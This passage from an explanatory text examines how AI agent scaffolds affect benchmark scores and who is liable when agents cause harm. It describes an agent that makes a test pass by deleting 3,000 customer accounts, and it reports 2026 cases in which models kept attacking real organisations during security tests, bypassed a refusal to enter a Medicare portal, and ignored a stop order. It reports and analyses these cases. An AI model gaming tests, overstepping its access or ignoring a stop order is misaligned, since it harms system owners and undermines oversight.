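For model A in the second scaffold, the additive prediction is 77.5% and the actual rate is 70%, so the residual is −7.5 points.

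In the real experiment, OpenCode had the best overall rating across models, and DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had consistently high valid completion rates in every scaffold. The ranking of the other scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark. A model's runs sometimes ended most cleanly in a different scaffold from the one where it scored best. Residuals for the same model and scaffold changed from positive to negative between benchmarks, so a pair that matched well on one kind of task matched badly on another. Token use was also hard to interpret, since a run can use few tokens just by stopping too early.

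### Failures that belong to the pair

The invented table shows why some failures can't be located in the model or the scaffold alone. Model A completes 95% of its runs in the first scaffold, and model B completes 90% of its runs in the second, so neither model A nor the second scaffold is generally unreliable. Perhaps the second scaffold waits for a closing phrase that model A tends to leave out. A developer could fix this by instructing the model to include the phrase or by changing the code that looks for it. *When Agents Fail* cites a study of reported software faults that found failures of this type, which appeared only when a particular model habit was combined with a particular way of parsing replies or handling context. Kimi K3's stalled run in PI, described earlier, is another example, since the shell had no time limit and the model did not set one.

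A tester can look for the location of a failure by replacing one part at a time.

| With another model | With another scaffold | Where the failure probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | the model |
| fails | succeeds | the scaffold |
| succeeds | succeeds | the pairing |
| fails | fails | both parts, the task or the grading |

Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closest to the third row. Astra did far better in the same Standard harness, and Sol did far better on the public games once the harness kept Sol's reasoning. The model and the harness both contributed to the failure, so each company could correctly blame the other's part.

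The replacement test has limits. A single success or failure may be chance, as Liu and Han's reruns showed, so each cell needs several runs. A much stronger model will overcome most scaffold faults, so a tester who always swaps in the strongest model will tend to blame the old model. The adapter can fail too, and *When Agents Fail* uses one that its own team wrote. Finding the part that caused a failure also doesn't establish who is liable for it.

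### What a score report has to state

A reader can tell which boundary a score uses only if the report states what the system kept, what help it had and what the tester counted. The table gives these facts for Astra's two scores.

| Fact | Standard score | Provider Adapter score |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Model setting | max reasoning | high reasoning |
| Tasks | hidden games | hidden games |
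| Kept between moves | visible notes | private reasoning and summaries |
| Tools added by the tester | none declared | none declared |
| Help written for these games | none | none, according to OpenAI |
| Counted as an action | a move in the game | a move in the game |
| Cost | $26,098 | $18,817 |

Each row can change how the score should be interpreted. Sol, for example, scored higher on the public games than on the hidden ones with the same harness. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which has a sandbox for running code, where the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners. The foundation treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no similar tools. The cost row matters because the foundation's policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in its table cost more than $17,000.

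For tasks with lasting effects, such as refunds or repairs, a report should also state whether the tester graded the final state or the results that the system released. It should give the share of runs that ended abnormally, because a model that scores 60% can have failed the other 40% of tasks outright, or solved some of them and then hung. It should say, next to the scores rather than in a footnote, whether every model in a comparison was tested under the same conditions.

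Neither column shows whether a model uses its own tools behind the provider's API. ARC Prize adds no tools by default, but *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model might do this, and the testers can't inspect it. The paper also expects good scaffolding ideas to move behind the API over time. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a method that outside researchers applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later sold it as part of the model o1. The Standard harness counts such features as part of the model, so the Standard score measures whatever the provider runs when it receives a request. Only the provider can say how much of that is the trained weights.

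## Who is responsible when a scaffolded system acts

Only people and organizations can pay damages or change how they work, so one or more of them must be responsible for a system's failure. The login system involves five parties. The model developer trained the weights, and the scaffold builder sells the coding system. The deployer is the company that runs the website and set the system up. The tool provider is a group of volunteers who publish a command-line database program, and the user is the programmer who typed the request.

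### A repair that deletes accounts

Suppose a login test tries to enter a sample account that has no stored password. Instead of correcting the login code, the model writes a command that deletes every account without a stored password. The test can no longer log in, so it passes, and the control loop ends the run. The command also deletes the accounts and photos of 3,000 customers who have no stored password because they sign in through another company's service.

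The command could reach real customers because the deployer had left a key to the live database in the project folder. The deployer had also turned off the setting that requires the user to approve each command. The control loop let the command through because its rules check file paths, not database commands. The database program ran the command as written.

Four questions about each party are easy to confuse. Causal contribution is about whether the harm would have happened if the party had acted differently. Control is about whether the party could have prevented the harm, and when. Foreseeability is about whether a reasonable party in that position would have expected harm of this kind. Legal liability is about whether a law makes the party pay compensation or a penalty.

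| Party | Causal contribution | Control | Foreseeability | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | trained the model that wrote the command | over the weights, before release | high for shortcuts in general, low for this database | possible, as maker of a component |
| Scaffold builder | wrote the loop that let the command through | over the loop's rules in every customer's runs | high, since deletion is an obvious hazard | likely, as maker of the product |
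| Deployer | left the key and turned off approval | over access and settings, at any time | high | likely, toward its customers |
| Tool provider | published the program that ran the command | over the program's warnings, but not its use | low | unlikely |
| User | typed the request | could have stopped the run while watching it | low, without knowing about the key | unlikely, since an employer usually answers for an employee's work |

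Small changes to the story would change these entries. If the database program had a preview mode that deleted records by mistake, the tool provider would be much more responsible. If the scaffold builder had warned in its manual that database commands bypass the scaffold's checks, more of the responsibility would move to the deployer.

Causal contributions can't be turned into percentages of blame. Suppose 10,000 runs produce 20 such deletions. A model half as likely to write the command would prevent 10 of them, a loop that holds every deletion for approval would prevent 18, and a key that gives access only to a copy of the database would prevent all 20. These add up to 48, more than the 20 deletions that occurred, because the measures prevent some of the same ones.

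Dividing the blame therefore requires considering other factors, such as how much effort each precaution takes. The deployer can replace the key in a few minutes, while retraining a model may take months. But one change to the loop by the scaffold builder can protect every customer, including those who would never think to check their keys.

### Whether responsibility follows the agent boundary

On a simple argument, whoever supplies an agent should answer for its acts, so we can identify the responsible party by finding where the agent ends. Under the model boundary that party is the model developer, and under the system boundary it is mainly the scaffold builder. The wide boundary adds the tool provider. This is practical because victims know whom to approach and companies know in advance what to insure.

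The deleted accounts are a counterexample to the view that responsibility lies only inside the agent's boundary. The deployer was the most careless of the five parties, but the key it left in the project folder is part of the environment under all three boundaries. Responsibility can be shared across a boundary because a harmful act usually needs both an agent that does something and surroundings that let it happen.

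A more general problem is that moving the agent's boundary doesn't change how probable a run was or what anyone did. The deployer left the key in the folder no matter what we count as the agent. If responsibility depends on what each party did and could have known, redescribing the system can't shift it from one party to another.

A party can also choose the boundary that suits it. The model developer can adopt the system boundary and argue that it supplied only weights, which do nothing until somebody builds an agent with them. The scaffold builder can adopt the model boundary and argue that its software only relayed what the agent decided. Each definition has supporters among technical writers. If a court accepted each company's definition, customers would have no claim against either.

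The argument works better when the parties draw the line before anything goes wrong. A contract can state that the scaffold builder checks commands and the deployer manages keys, and both will act differently because of it. The boundary is then a division of work, but it binds only those who agreed to it, and the customers who lost their photos did not. The contract also should not assign a party a task it cannot perform, such as reviewing records that only the other party can read.

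### Models, systems and products in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, separates models from systems. According to one of its recitals, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. Companies that supply general-purpose models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on those models. A company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name is the system's provider, and an organization that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

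The Act has no category for the scaffold, which is part of the system. In the login example, the scaffold builder is the provider of the system, so the Act draws its line close to the system boundary. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also use something like the training rule. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. Writing prompts, loops and memory files doesn't train the model, so it doesn't make a scaffold builder a model provider.

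Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, so if the website's company rewrote the coding system's prompt to make it rank applicants, the company would take on the provider's duties, even without changing the weights or the loop. The original provider would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

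The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that each supplier will give. Those who publish tools under a free and open-source license are exempt, so the volunteers in the example would be too.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force, postponing the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary coding system is not normally high-risk, so Article 25 would not cover the case of the deleted accounts even after those dates. The Act also imposes duties and fines but does not compensate victims.

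The revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, and the victim does not have to prove fault. Software is a product under the directive, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration.

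A customer who lost photos could therefore claim against the scaffold builder as manufacturer of the coding system, and perhaps against the model developer as manufacturer of a component. The model developer has a defense if the defect came from the coding system's design, such as a loop that never checks database commands. The deployer did not make the coding system, but it might count as the manufacturer of its own website's software. The customer could also rely on contract or data protection law.

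The directive answers both objections to the boundary argument. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the others. A company also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim. Drawing the boundary differently in a contract may change how the companies divide the cost, but it doesn't change the victim's right to compensation.

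The directive still leaves gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property and data that they don't use professionally. Someone could claim for lost family photos, but the deployer couldn't claim for its own database. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. A coding system sold in October 2026 therefore falls under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

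### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance addressed mainly to organizations that deploy agents. It recommends that they limit risks before deployment, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help end users act responsibly.

The framework includes instructions, memory and tools in an agent, along with a model, which is close to the wide boundary. It still holds organizations accountable for the agents they deploy, rather than placing all responsibility on whoever supplies the components, and advises them to divide responsibilities among their own staff and outside suppliers. In the login example, the company would have to decide who may issue database keys and which commands need approval, and tell its programmers what the system can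 do.

EU law and the Singapore framework therefore draw the boundary of the agent or system differently, but both divide responsibility among several parties. The main difference is that only EU law is binding. A customer could not sue the website's company solely for ignoring the Singapore framework, though a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does.

### The scaffold as a layer to govern

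A 2026 report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau argues that rules for AI should name the scaffold separately. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* defines an agent as one or more models embedded in a harness. The report separates the harness from the environment, such as files, browsers and databases, and from the platform, the commercial channel through which a customer gets the agent.

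Liu divides the harness into eight layers, numbered from the choice of model at the bottom to the user's controls at the top. Five of them are directly relevant to the deleted accounts. The parties in the last column come from the example and do not appear in Liu's report.

| Layer | Question about the deletion | Party that could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Did the instructions forbid changes to live data? | scaffold builder, deployer |
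| Tools | Why did the system have a key to the live database? | deployer |
| Permissions | Why did a deletion run without approval? | scaffold builder, deployer |
| Control loop | Why did passing tests end the run? | scaffold builder |
| Records | Can anybody reconstruct what happened? | scaffold builder, deployer |

Naming the layer where a decision was made is more precise than attributing the decision to the "system," but it doesn't necessarily identify a single responsible party. The permissions layer, for example, contains both the scaffold builder's rule and the deployer's setting.

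Liu is concerned that approving a model, or a whole system, may implicitly approve whatever harness surrounds it. The report recommends reviewing the model, the harness configuration and the finished application separately, and notes that most current governance instruments don't mention the harness. A regulator who approved the coding system in general would not have approved it with a live key and no confirmation step. Separate review would have required someone to write those settings down.

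The report also points out that some providers compact the context of a long run into a summary that people can't read, so an investigator may be unable to find out why the agent acted as it did. Liu recommends that buyers insist on readable summaries. Unreadable summaries also matter for liability because, under the EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't.

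The evidence for treating the harness as a separate source of risk is mixed. Liu cites a safety benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60%, but the benchmark's explanation, a lack of robustness and risk awareness, could apply to the models as easily as to their harnesses. Liu's report also describes an agent that kept deleting a researcher's emails after the researcher told it to stop. Either a working stop button in the harness or a model that obeyed would have prevented this. The argument for naming the harness in law is stronger than the argument that it is to blame for such failures, because regulators can only check settings that somebody has documented.

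### Three companies and one testing partner

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies reported that their models had entered other organizations' systems during security tests. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests were built with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected.

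Anthropic blames the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular and calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In this account, the agent is the model, which acted on false information from its surroundings. If the agent is the whole system, however, the prompt is part of it, so the agent had a false belief built in and the fault was at least partly inside the agent.

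The models' behavior suggests that some of the failure was their own. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognizing that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against treating this as a controlled comparison because the three models faced different exercises, but it judges that Mythos 5's conduct fell short and that the model needs further training.

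News coverage attributed the act more firmly to the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. Anthropic denies that any model deliberately tried to escape and describes the route to the internet as an open path. A model that breaks through a barrier seems more responsible than one that follows an open path, though the three organizations suffered the same intrusion either way.

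Anthropic attributes the failure mainly to the harness and to operations, but says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That approach fits Anthropic's position, since the company trained the models, wrote the prompt and commissioned the tests. The phrase is not an admission of legal liability. Whether the agent includes the prompt or only the model doesn't change Anthropic's responsibility, because it supplied both.

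Meta's account, which followed in August, named its partner. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that a spokesperson attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The model, Muse Spark 1.1, then exploited a weakness in an outside service. This account attributes the access to Irregular and the exploit to the model, but gives Meta no part in either, although Meta had chosen the tester and trained the model. The statement was early, however, and Meta promised a full review.

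Irregular confirmed to Griffin and Metz that Meta's incident involved the same testing-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI reported a similar breach that week, and an unnamed source linked it to the same evaluation. In the passage of *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI names Irregular as the tester but blames "a testing-environment misconfiguration" without saying whose it was.

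Of the three companies, one described what happened as a misunderstanding between two parties, one as a partner's mistake, and one as a mistake, without saying whose it was. The technical facts were much alike, so the wording is better evidence of how each company presented its role than of where its agent ended.

### OpenAI's admission in Australia

The Australian case began in June 2026, when OpenAI's models were looking up statistics about Australia to answer research questions during training and evaluation. This was not a security exercise, but one of the models got into a non-public part of a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI found the breach in August and notified the government on 10 September by writing to a general email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

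Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described an agent that "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and found a way around the refusal. OpenAI told the publication that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. Both statements attribute the act to the agent, but Albanese describes it as breaking a rule, while OpenAI separates its models' conduct from the company's intentions.

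OpenAI's wording also varied. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the models accessed the sites in ways they were "not authorised to". At the hearing on 6 October, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon described access in ways the models "were not directed to", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Authorization had to come from the Australian government as the owner of the sites, while direction would have come from OpenAI. Access can be both unauthorized and undirected, so the lack of direction does not excuse the lack of authorization.

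OpenAI classes such events as "misalignment", which locates the problem in the model's behavior, but some of its remedies change the scaffold and its surroundings. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that these include extra precautions in the training environment and an alarm that goes off when a model uses the internet in the wrong way. Kwon also advised Australian organizations to invest more in protecting their websites, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is reasonable advice about other people's agents, but it asks the owners of the environment to bear part of the cost of OpenAI's own agents.

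| Account | Part blamed | Where the agent seems to end | What the account leaves less visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | test setup, shared with a partner | at the model | differences between the models |
| Meta, August | the partner's configuration | at the model | Meta's choice and supervision of the tester |
| OpenAI, October | the model's behavior and the company's slow response | at the model | the permissions the model had during training |

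Kwon's clearest admission was about how long OpenAI took to inform the government. "Our response here was not good enough," he told the hearing, according to The Straits Times. Staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted more facts before contacting anyone. People made those decisions after the run had ended, and OpenAI would be responsible for them wherever we drew the agent boundary.

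At the time of the hearing, the Australian government was considering whether the breach had broken the law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome a reporting duty. Information Age reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. A reporting duty would have to fall on the company that holds the records of the run, because the website's owner may not know that an agent was there.
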